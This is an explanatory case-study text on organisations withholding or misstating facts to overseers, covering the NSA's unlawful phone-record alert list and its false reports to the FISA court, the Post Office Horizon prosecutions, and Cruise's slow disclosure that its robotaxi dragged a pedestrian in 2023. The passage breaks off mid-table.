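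The lawyer who drafted the first report seems to have assumed that the list worked like one in another NSA programme. On 12 August 2006 he sent the draft to colleagues and asked them to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The reports also misstated the list's size. In December 2008 the agency told the court that the list held 27,090 numbers, but this was the count of approved entries in a different list, which recorded every number staff had assessed and whether it had passed the test.

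Several people or offices had a chance to catch the error. In April 2006, before the first order was issued, the NSA's inspector general suggested that it describe the alert process, but the agency's staff did not adopt the suggestion. He later focused on searches of the stored records because the department running the alert list had indicated to his office that every number on it was approved. In January 2008, managers decided that monthly meetings between oversight and operational staff were no longer necessary and ended them. Justice Department lawyers attended at least eight oversight sessions, but there is no sign that anyone raised the problem there.

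The agency's own checks had missed the error for more than two years. It came out on 9 January 2009, when the department's lawyers asked about the list at a briefing and an NSA official described how the list really worked. The lawyers emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood, received confirmation on 14 January and notified the court on the 15th.

The agency's first attempt at a repair also failed. Between 20 and 24 January it loaded the wrong list, which contained about 27,000 approved numbers, including roughly 600 that had not gone through the required legal review. It then shut down the alert system.

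### What Judge Walton ordered

Reggie Walton, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court judge handling the matter, asked the government to name everyone in the executive branch who had known about the unapproved numbers, and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings. The government answered on 17 February, and on 2 March he issued the court's *Order* (2009).

Walton wrote that the agency's interpretation of "archived data" "strains credulity". It would have let the NSA choose when the court's rule applied, because the NSA itself decided when and where to store the records. He thought the agency's real fault was treating these records like any others it collected.

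Walton was also unimpressed by the government's fixes. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers over five days without realising which database they were using. The agency retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately turn on access, but two analysts later ran searches with 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. Walton concluded that nobody "inside or outside of the NSA" could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying.

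His evidence included Alexander's admission that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. Few people understand every part of any large computer system, so that alone need not be alarming. But the agency also had no reliable way to combine what its specialists knew, though its assurances to the court required someone to do so.

Walton could have stopped the collection, but he let the NSA keep receiving records because the government had told him it was vital to national security. He barred the agency from searching them for intelligence without the court's permission for each number. If there was an imminent threat to life, the NSA could search first, as long as it told the court by five o'clock on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the data to test repairs and check compliance.

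Walton also asked the government to justify the programme's value. It had cited 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations that the FBI opened as a result. Walton replied that opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant by itself. By August, the Department of Justice was citing 27 full investigations that had begun at least partly because of the records. This is stronger evidence of usefulness, though an investigation may still find nothing.

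### What the agency's review found

Alexander had ordered a full review of the system in January. A team of engineers, lawyers and analysts drew a diagram of the system, divided it into eight main parts and 248 smaller ones, and compared them with 93 requirements (NSA, 2009). They reported nine areas of concern beyond the problems the agency already knew about.

The largest failures, taken from the review and Walton's order, were of several kinds:

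| What happened | When | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| The alert list compared unapproved numbers with incoming records | May 2006 to January 2009 | 15,900 unapproved numbers in January 2009 |
| A search tool looked up unapproved numbers in the records | May 2006 to February 2009 | Not stated |
| Analysts searched the records without realising it | April 2008 | 31 analysts and 2,373 numbers |
| Staff marked American numbers as approved without legal review | May 2006 to February 2009 | About 3,000 numbers |
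| Analysts at other agencies could open search results through an NSA database | Until June 2009 | About 200 outside analysts had access |

The search tool gave analysts a summary of a phone number's activity, including how many calls it had made and the dates of the first and last. It combined the court-ordered records with other NSA data and did not show where the results came from. Some analysts without authority to see the court-ordered records saw them unknowingly.

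Oversight staff had similar gaps in their knowledge. Until January 2009, the NSA's compliance office didn't know that one of the programme's databases existed, so nobody audited it. Auditors later checked samples of past searches of that database and found no improper ones. In the summer of 2008, the agency removed a link that analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center used to open search results. A year later it learned that anyone who had kept the web address could still open them.

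The NSA blamed a lack of shared understanding among its technical, legal, operational and oversight staff, the complexity of the system, and differences between the rules for its programmes. Oversight had also focused on what analysts searched for, but automated tools caused much of the trouble.

The agency sent the review to four congressional committees on 30 June 2009. In September, the court let it resume deciding for itself which numbers met the test. Homan and Kincaid (2014) report that the NSA told the court of further mishandling that month. Walton nevertheless renewed the programme on 30 October, after a hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that he let analysts share results with NSA colleagues who had suitable training, which made one of the practices behind the violations lawful.

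### Whether the agency misled the court

Walton found that the government had repeatedly given the court inaccurate descriptions, but he did not find that anyone had lied. The documents allow two readings of what happened.

Alexander's answer to Walton about who knew is the best evidence for deliberate deception. It lists eleven NSA employees, including agency lawyers and the programme's managers, who knew, or may have known, before 9 January 2009 that the alert list included unapproved numbers. Most had been in a position to know since May 2006, and five were on the distribution list for the reports that wrongly described the alert list as containing only approved numbers. Alexander cautioned that being on the distribution list did not prove someone had read the reports, and the agency has not released any record of who did.

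The declaration also describes the official who reviewed the first draft for the department running the list. Alexander wrote that this official thought the description was "legally correct", although it left out one of the list's two parts, the one with the unapproved numbers. If the official noticed the omission in 2006, he let the court receive a statement he knew was incomplete because he thought the difference had no legal importance. The wording doesn't make clear whether he noticed it then or only explained it that way in 2009.

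The evidence for honest confusion is broader. In 2006, when no judge was asking questions, the drafting lawyer emailed several colleagues to ask them to check his work, which someone planning to deceive the court would hardly have done. The designers misread "archived data" and so believed the list was lawful, which gave them less reason to lie. When the Justice Department asked how the list worked, an NSA official explained it. The agency made other mistakes that brought it no benefit, such as reporting the wrong number of entries to the court and loading the wrong list during the repair.

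Alexander is a less reliable witness to motive, because he was defending his agency against possible contempt proceedings when he wrote that he had found no sign of anyone deliberately giving the court false information. He also noted that none of the 275 reports to the FBI had used an unapproved number as the starting point for a search of the stored records, which suggests that the barrier there had largely worked. In one case, though, the unlawful comparison did contribute to a report. An alert from an unapproved number led a supervisor to approve that number, and the resulting search gave the FBI 11 new ones.

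Confusion explains more of the record than a plan to deceive does. It accounts for the alert list, the unknown database, and the analysts who did not know what they were searching. Much of this resembles structural secrecy, because each group knew its own part and nobody compared the parts. But some employees knew how the list worked and received reports that contradicted what they knew. The agency was at least careless when it promised a court that it was following the rules without checking its software against them.

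Two years later, the court found another serious misstatement, this time about the NSA's collection of internet communications. Judge John Bates wrote in October 2011 that it was the third substantial misrepresentation about a major programme that the government had disclosed in less than three years. After three such errors, the agency had good reason to doubt its own descriptions of its programmes. The government reported the errors to the court itself, which suggests that it had no settled policy of deception.

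### Clapper's answer to the Senate

The programme was still secret when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 12 March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and when Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly."

Wyden had sent Clapper the question the day before, and as a member of the committee he already knew about the phone records. Clapper's answer therefore misled the public and any members of Congress who had not read the classified briefings, but not Wyden.

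Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders to the phone company Verizon, and the *Guardian* published it on 5 June. Clapper then told NBC that he had replied in the "most truthful, or least untruthful manner". He argued that "collecting" data could mean looking at it, much as a reader takes a book from a library shelf and opens it. In a letter to the committee on 21 June, he apologised for his answer, called it "clearly erroneous" and gave a different explanation. He wrote that he had been thinking of a programme that collected the content of foreigners' communications and had not thought of the phone records.

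These explanations are hard to reconcile. If Clapper chose the least untruthful answer because of what "collect" might mean, he had the phone records in mind and had not forgotten them. His general counsel, Robert Litt, later supported the second explanation, saying that Clapper had misunderstood the question.

Clapper had known about the programme. Alexander's declaration, published with the Department of Justice memorandum, records that he gave Clapper "detailed information" about the alert list problem on 10 February 2009, when Clapper was the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The programme was large and under Clapper's supervision, and he had received notice of the question. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that he forgot what he had learned four years earlier or misunderstood the question under pressure.

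His conduct after the hearing is easier to judge. According to his own letter, his staff admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon afterwards. Even if the original answer was an honest slip, his office then knowingly left a false public statement uncorrected, and had still not corrected it when the leak appeared almost three months after the hearing.

Clapper's defenders say that he could not correct the record without revealing a classified programme. The unravelling argument implies that declining to answer would also have revealed something, since an official with nothing to hide could have said no. But officials often ask to discuss a subject in closed session, and if Clapper had routinely done so, the public would have learned little from the request.

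Two days after the leak, President Barack Obama assured the public that Congress and the FISC fully oversaw the programme. The court had intervened in 2009, but Walton had written in his order that it had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor a system this large. The false description had lasted so long because of that reliance. The public could not read his order until September 2013, when the government released it with other documents in response to a freedom of information request by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as Forbes reported.

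### The deleted records and the end of the programme

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised bulk collection. Congress ended it that year with the USA FREEDOM Act.

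Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records. When the FISC approved a target, the companies gave the NSA the records of the target's contacts and of those people's contacts. Even so, in 2017 the agency received more than 534 million records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets.

On 23 May 2018, the NSA began deleting every call record it had received under this system since 2015. It announced the deletions five weeks later, on 28 June. Its analysts had noticed irregularities in the data from some phone companies, which had sent records the agency had no right to receive. The NSA could not separate these from the lawful records, so it deleted them all.

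This time the problem began outside the NSA, and the agency lost data it wanted to keep, so there is little reason to suspect that it meant to collect too much. But it was again too confident about the repair. In June 2018 it said that the root cause had been dealt with, yet in October it received more records it was not entitled to have. The public learned of this only in June 2019, from documents the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained.

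The NSA had stopped using the system by early 2019. In August, Clapper's successor, Dan Coats, told Congress that the agency had suspended it because of its limited intelligence value, its cost and the problems with compliance and data quality. He still asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently in case the agency needed it again. Congress let the authority expire in March 2020, shortly after the oversight board reported that the system had cost about $100 million in four years and had led to one significant investigation.

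## The Post Office and the Horizon accounting system

In 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Horizon sometimes reported that cash was missing when it wasn't. For about twenty years, the Post Office told courts, members of Parliament and the people who ran its branches that Horizon's figures were reliable. Courts convicted roughly 1,000 people in cases that relied on those figures.

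The Post Office was much slower to disclose what it knew than the government lawyers who told the surveillance court about the NSA's false reports within a week of discovering them. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office in writing that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. People convicted using Horizon evidence first saw that advice in November 2020.

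### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

Sub-postmasters run most branches. They are self-employed and work under a contract with the Post Office, often from a counter in their own shop. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Peter Fraser (2019) describes how Horizon recorded every sale, bill payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to work out how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Horizon handled about six million transactions a day across the country, but most calculations were simple addition.

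Every four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If there was a shortfall, the sub-postmaster could either "make good" by paying it immediately or "settle centrally", which meant asking for time to pay. The branch could not begin its next trading period until the sub-postmaster had chosen one.

Some sub-postmasters who couldn't pay declared that the missing cash was in the till, hoping that the error would correct itself. This kept the shop open, but it was false accounting, so a loss that didn't exist could lead an honest person to commit a crime.

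### A £24,000 shortfall at Dalmellington

In October 2015 a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington, a village in south-west Scotland, took £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch that she also ran. She scanned the barcode on the pouch and pressed Enter to record its arrival. The screen did not clear, so she pressed Enter three more times. Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time, so it counted the same pouch four times.

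Suppose the till already held £2,000 and Horizon's figure agreed:

| | Cash in the till | Cash according to Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Recorded for the delivery | £8,000 | 4 × £8,000 = £32,000 |
| After the delivery | £10,000 | £34,000 |

The branch now appeared to be £24,000 short, although nobody had lost or taken anything.

Double-entry bookkeeping could not catch this mistake. Robert Worden, the Post Office's computer expert, explains in a passage Fraser reproduces that a bookkeeper enters each transaction in two places, so an error in one column makes the totals disagree. But each false delivery at Dalmellington came with its own matching entry, so the books still balanced. Someone could find the mistake only by counting the cash or checking what the other branch had sent.

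Fujitsu, the computer company that supplied Horizon, searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries over five years. Post Office staff or sub-postmasters had already corrected 108 of them. The sub-postmistress at Dalmellington could also point to four identical sums for a single pouch, while a sub-postmaster who was short by an odd amount after five weeks of trading had much less evidence of what had gone wrong.

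### Contracts, courts and the burden of proof

The standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses caused by their assistants. Under this wording, a sub-postmaster who had made no mistake owed nothing for a computer fault, but the Post Office treated any unexplained shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt. Its helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

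Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, and called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls that eventually reached about £25,000. The Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial, and in January 2007 the High Court held that, because he had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. The Post Office had spent about thirteen times the disputed sum, which suggests it also cared about the effect on other sub-postmasters.

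Criminal courts also tended to trust the computer. Until April 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the machine was working properly. Parliament had repealed that rule in 1999, and the repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it did not, so the law encouraged the automation bias already common among computer users. Fujitsu's fault records contained the evidence that could have rebutted this presumption, but defendants did not know the records existed.

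In England and Wales, the Post Office usually investigated and prosecuted these cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. It often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting because, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a conviction for theft would probably mean immediate prison, while someone who admitted false accounting could hope for a suspended or community sentence. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting and paid the Post Office £36,000 that she didn't owe.

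The Post Office could have reduced the risk of error by investigating shortfalls properly. Pam Stubbs, a sub-postmistress, complained of repeated shortfalls, and by her account the Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. In a March 2019 judgment, which appears in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, Fraser concluded that Fujitsu had merely asserted that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He did not consider that an investigation in any normal sense.

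### The number of people harmed

The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. Lower totals in the press, such as 700, often exclude cases brought by prosecutors other than the Post Office, including the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

Many more people lost their branches or paid for losses that had never happened. By July 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Some had paid tens or hundreds of pounds, while others had gone to prison or lost their homes and businesses. Some also faced public abuse from neighbours who believed the charges.

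Families told the Post Office that six former sub-postmasters and seven other people had killed themselves because of false shortfalls shown by Horizon. Williams had no medical evidence to confirm the cause of each death, but he considers the connection a real possibility. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

### What people knew before 2013

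According to the inquiry, some Fujitsu employees knew before the first branches went live that Horizon could show gains and losses that did not exist. Support engineers later kept logs of individual incidents and known errors. One fault was named after Callendar Square, a branch in Falkirk. Fraser found that it had been in the system for five years before anyone properly identified it, although a Fujitsu engineer wrote that its effects appeared "most weeks".

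At first, structural secrecy might explain why such knowledge did not reach the Post Office's leaders. An engineer who closed a ticket about one branch had no reason to know that a sub-postmaster elsewhere was about to stand trial. But several warnings reached the Post Office itself:

- **2004:** The Post Office was suing Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire. Jason Coyne, an expert whom both sides had instructed, found the branch's computer system clearly defective. The Post Office paid her to settle, and the confidential agreement kept his opinion from other sub-postmasters.
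- **May 2009:** A trade magazine published the stories of several sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses. One of them, Alan Bates, had lost his own branch in 2003, and later that year he founded a campaign group with others in the same position.
- **August 2010:** Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, wrote a defence of Horizon for Post Office executives. He advised against an independent review because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court.
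- **Autumn 2010:** Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a new bug that could make a branch appear to balance when it did not.

Fujitsu's *Receipts and Payments Mismatch* describes the 2010 bug, which caused discrepancies to disappear from branch accounts. Staff who met to discuss the bug noted that news of it could damage confidence in Horizon and help sub-postmasters who were contesting the system's figures in court. One solution they discussed was for Fujitsu to change a branch's figures remotely, though they recognised that doing this without telling the sub-postmaster would raise moral questions.

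A document about the bug reached Post Office lawyers on Friday 8 October 2010. The following Monday, Seema Misra went on trial for stealing £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. The prosecution did not tell her about the bug. Its expert witness, the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins, had written about the problem days earlier but did not mention it in court. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

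The bug could not have caused the losses at her branch, because it arose in the version of Horizon introduced in 2010, and the Post Office had suspended her in 2008. But her defence was that Horizon could go wrong, and the Post Office had just received evidence that it could. One of its lawyers later wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming the system.

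### Second Sight's report and the Clarke advice

In 2012, under pressure from a group of MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to examine disputed cases. In its interim report of 8 July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems in the software. It also said the Post Office had told it about two defects that had produced wrong balances or transactions at 76 branches. The Post Office's public statements emphasised the first finding.

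Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted cases for the Post Office, noticed that Jenkins had told Second Sight about the bugs but had also signed statements for criminal trials that supported Horizon and did not mention them. In an advice dated 15 July, Clarke wrote that Jenkins had broken his duty as an expert witness and that the Post Office should never use him again. The Post Office also had to find out which defendants should have been told about the bugs. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. If so, some of the blame belongs to the lawyers who relied on him.

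The Post Office had stopped bringing prosecutions based on Horizon by autumn 2013. Clarke's firm reviewed past cases, including its own. Some convicted people received Second Sight's report but not Clarke's advice, from which they would have learned that the prosecution's main witness on Horizon was unreliable.

Clarke had also recommended a weekly conference call to keep information about Horizon's faults in one place. On 2 August he wrote again, because someone had told him, using the word "shredded", of an instruction to destroy the minutes of an early call. He warned that destroying such records to avoid disclosing them could be a crime. Clarke had not heard the instruction himself, so his note is strong evidence that someone reported it to him but weaker evidence of who gave it or what was destroyed.

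### Whether anyone else could alter a branch's accounts

Prosecutors often argued that because only branch staff could enter transactions, someone in the branch must have taken any missing money or made a mistake. That argument failed if Fujitsu could change the accounts from outside. Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's acceptance, which ordinary corrections required.

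The Post Office had several chances to learn that Fujitsu could change Horizon's records. In 2011 its auditors, Ernst & Young, warned that Fujitsu staff had excessive access to its systems. In 2014 the Post Office asked the accounting firm Deloitte to review the assurance it had about Horizon. Deloitte identified a function that let Fujitsu add a "balancing transaction" without the sub-postmaster's approval, though it knew of only one use of this function in the newer version of Horizon. It also found that some privileged users could, at least in theory, alter or delete stored data and hide that they had done so. Deloitte summarised its work that June in a briefing intended for the board.

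In August 2015 the BBC programme *Panorama* interviewed Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee who said that he and his colleagues had changed branch data without sub-postmasters knowing. The Post Office responded that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove transactions once a branch had recorded them. Even if inserting a transaction does not count as editing one, the sub-postmaster still had to pay for the resulting shortfall. The statement also ignored Deloitte's warning about privileged users.

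### The courts and Parliament

In 2016 Bates and other sub-postmasters began a lawsuit that grew to 555 claimants. The Post Office fought it hard. In March 2019 Fraser ruled that the contract required the Post Office to act in good faith, and that it could not treat a disputed shortfall as a debt merely because the sub-postmaster had submitted the accounts. The Post Office then asked him to step down for apparent bias, and he refused.

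*Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, December 2019) concluded that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust and that its successor had also contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Post Office had for some time acknowledged only three bugs, but by the trial, experts for both sides agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies.

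Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) conclude in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party should present a realistic case backed by careful evidence. They had represented the sub-postmasters, so they were not neutral, but Fraser's judgment supports their conclusion. The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case, and most of the money went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

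The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible and the prosecutions an affront to justice. Most other convicted people had not appealed. By January 2024, when a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue, courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. That May, Parliament passed an Act quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland soon passed its own. Legislators accepted that they might clear a few guilty people, because examining every case would have taken years.

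### What the chief executive and board knew

After Fraser's second judgment, Bates told Computer Weekly that the Post Office had either known how bad Horizon was and covered it up, or suffered from "incompetent management and lack of control", or possibly both. The question is hardest to answer for Paula Vennells, chief executive from 2012 to 2019, and the directors she reported to.

Vennells told the inquiry in May 2024 that she had been too trusting and that colleagues had not given her important information. She said she had not seen Clarke's advice at the time, and she denied taking part in a cover-up. She also said that Fujitsu's UK head had once compared Horizon's security to Fort Knox.

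Some evidence supports her account. On 16 July 2013, the day after Clarke signed his advice, the board discussed Second Sight's report while Susan Crichton, the Post Office's chief lawyer, waited outside. She had expected to address the directors, but nobody called her in. Alice Perkins, who chaired the board, also said she had not known about the advice. If both accounts are right, the directors never heard the most important legal warning in the case from the person best placed to explain it.

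Other evidence counts against Vennells. In June 2012 she told MPs that the Post Office had won every prosecution involving Horizon. At the inquiry she accepted that this was untrue but said she had relied on what her staff told her. In July 2013 she discussed reviewing past false accounting cases with her communications director, Mark Davies. He warned her that looking back five or ten years would put the story on the front pages, and she replied that she would follow his advice. This looks like blame avoidance, although she told the inquiry she did not remember consciously deciding against a review.

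An email Vennells sent in January 2015, before she appeared in front of a parliamentary committee, is harder to interpret. She asked colleagues whether anyone could access Horizon remotely. She wanted "the true answer" but added that she hoped it was no and that she needed to be able to say so. She would have had less reason to ask if she already knew the answer, but telling her staff what she needed to say also made it harder for them to tell her that remote access was possible.

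Perkins had heard doubts too. Her notes of a September 2011 meeting with an Ernst & Young partner describe Horizon as a real risk and include the question of whether it recorded data accurately. She told the inquiry that she had not connected this with the prosecutions.

Vennells and the board knew by July 2013 that defects in Horizon had affected branch accounts. It is less certain that they understood what the bugs meant for past convictions, or that they knew remote access was possible when the Post Office denied it. The recipients of Clarke's advice are much less likely to have been honestly mistaken about the convictions. The inquiry found that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original Horizon could produce false figures. That finding does not establish whether a particular person was lying or careless,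 and Williams has postponed the detailed evidence to later volumes.

### Why each prosecution made the next denial more likely

In 2000 the Post Office could have admitted that Horizon had early faults, corrected some accounts and carried on. Instead, it secured about 700 convictions over some fourteen years, roughly one a week. Each conviction added another person who might appeal, claim compensation and ask why nobody had disclosed the faults.

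The government now offers a fixed £600,000 to a person whose conviction has been overturned. At that rate, fifty wrongful convictions a year added £30 million annually to the cost of admitting the truth, besides what the Post Office owed people it had not prosecuted. A lawyer in 2005 could have seen that the total was rising, though nobody could have known that figure then.

In 2010, Ismay wrote that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to halt its prosecutions, and the Court of Appeal might question past convictions and prison sentences. In the disclosure model where disclosing bad news does a leader a fixed amount of harm, doubling that harm doubles the range of bad news the leader prefers to keep quiet. The model treats the harm as given, but the Post Office increased it by continuing to prosecute.

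Convictions also seemed to prove that Horizon worked. Vennells cited the Post Office's supposed record of success to MPs, although many defendants had pleaded guilty to avoid prison and could not have seen the fault logs. A manager who knew nothing of those logs might sincerely have concluded that hundreds of guilty pleas could not all be wrong. The prosecutions could also give a manager who did know about the logs more reason to stay silent.

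The Post Office set up a mediation scheme in 2013 but became unwilling to mediate with convicted applicants, partly because anything it conceded might help them appeal. It ended Second Sight's work in 2015. In early 2016, a barrister's review for the new chair, Tim Parker, recommended further work on remote access. When Bates and the others sued, the Post Office stopped that review on legal advice and moved the work under its litigation lawyers, where the results were more likely to stay confidential. Parker did not give the review to the full board, also on legal advice.

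Each of these decisions had a defensible legal reason, since an organisation facing a lawsuit need not help its opponents. But the Post Office had also been a prosecutor, with a continuing duty to disclose evidence that might clear the people it had convicted. Its lawyers let the defence of the lawsuit interfere with that duty. By the time the case reached Fraser, admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have meant conceding hundreds of criminal cases as well as the lawsuit.

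### Compensation, the inquiry and the police since 2025

The scandal has now cost far more than an early correction would have. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. The average was roughly £124,000 each, but individual payments vary widely. The schemes had settled 87% of the claims they had received. In June 2026 MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim contribution immediately, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

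The government has also ordered an investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, the consultancy Kroll found in 2024 that the Capture system, which some branches used between 1992 and 2000, was probably faulty too. Williams began his inquiry assuming that the current version of Horizon was much more robust than earlier versions, but he wrote in 2025 that evidence from Fujitsu and sub-postmasters had cast some doubt on this.

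Williams has published only the first volume of his report, on the human impact and compensation. In July 2026 he said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that he would publish the other five volumes together and was still "some months away" from finishing. He must first warn the people and organisations he intends to criticise and consider their replies.

The police investigation is also years from completion. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that by late November 2026 detectives had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution and had more than 50 people of interest. The commander in charge, who had 135 investigators, had said earlier in the year that he would need 210 to have the files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

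## Cruise and the San Francisco robotaxi accident of 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Senior leaders at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), discussed the dragging the next morning, but the company did not tell the public about it until 24 October, the day California suspended its driverless permits.

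Most of the evidence comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released in January of that year. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise and GM were its clients, and it interviewed none of the regulators.

### How the car misjudged the collision

The pedestrian had entered a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled. She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking by the time she landed. It started braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

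Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), however, argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact but was not programmed to recognise that the Nissan was about to hit someone in the next lane.

The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly by estimating which side of the car had been hit, based on the object's last recorded position. Just before the impact, the car's laser distance sensor (lidar) could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software treated side impacts as less serious and ordered the car to pull over when it should have ordered an emergency stop.

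The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its digital map ruled out that spot. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again and reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The car stopped again because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

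Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* adds that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait after such a crash for a remote operator's confirmation before moving.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Some people working for Cruise had seen signs of the dragging that night. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and found skin two to three car lengths behind the stopped car. According to notes of later interviews, one remote operator in Arizona had seen and heard "the bumps", and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the two operators to check the notes. Cruise did not interview the remote operators until 10 October. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) criticises this gap, noting that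 the contractors seemed to know almost at once what the crisis team had to work out for itself.

The car's full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. An engineer, Matt Wood, had already concluded from other data that the dragging had occurred, and he posted this at 3:45 in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 where the dragging was discussed, and the senior leadership discussed it again at 6:45.

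Cruise's leaders probably did not know about the dragging until about dawn, for reasons that resemble structural secrecy. After the 6:45 meeting, the leadership as a group could no longer claim ignorance, although some individuals still could. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he learned of the dragging only around noon.

### What reporters heard

Early news stories blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan. Within 35 minutes of the accident, Cruise had made a 21-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before Cruise's car dragged her. Staff played it to reporters. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team did not yet know that this was misleading.

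At the 6:45 meeting, Cruise's chief executive Kyle Vogt and others considered correcting the company's public account but decided against it. One participant recalled someone arguing that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. An employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, though senior members of the communications team knew by then that the car had moved again.

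On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the claim the next day. Cruise's favourable video had reached reporters within hours of the accident, but the company took 22 days to admit the dragging publicly, a difference that slow internal reporting cannot explain.

### How Cruise relied on a video

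Cruise treated regulators differently. Its staff planned to play them the full video and answer questions, without volunteering that the car had dragged anyone. They contacted five sets of officials on 3 October:

| Officials | What happened | Who raised the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Wood played the full video twice over a poor connection | Nobody |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | The video kept freezing or going blank; at least two participants said Wood once paused it after the impact and did not resume | Nobody |
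| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the driverless permits | Most Cruise participants who remembered the video recalled the full version, with glitches; the DMV said it ended at the first stop | Nobody |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Wood played the full video several times without trouble | The officials |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services | A Cruise employee said he offered the video by telephone; the CPUC analyst denied it under oath | Nobody |

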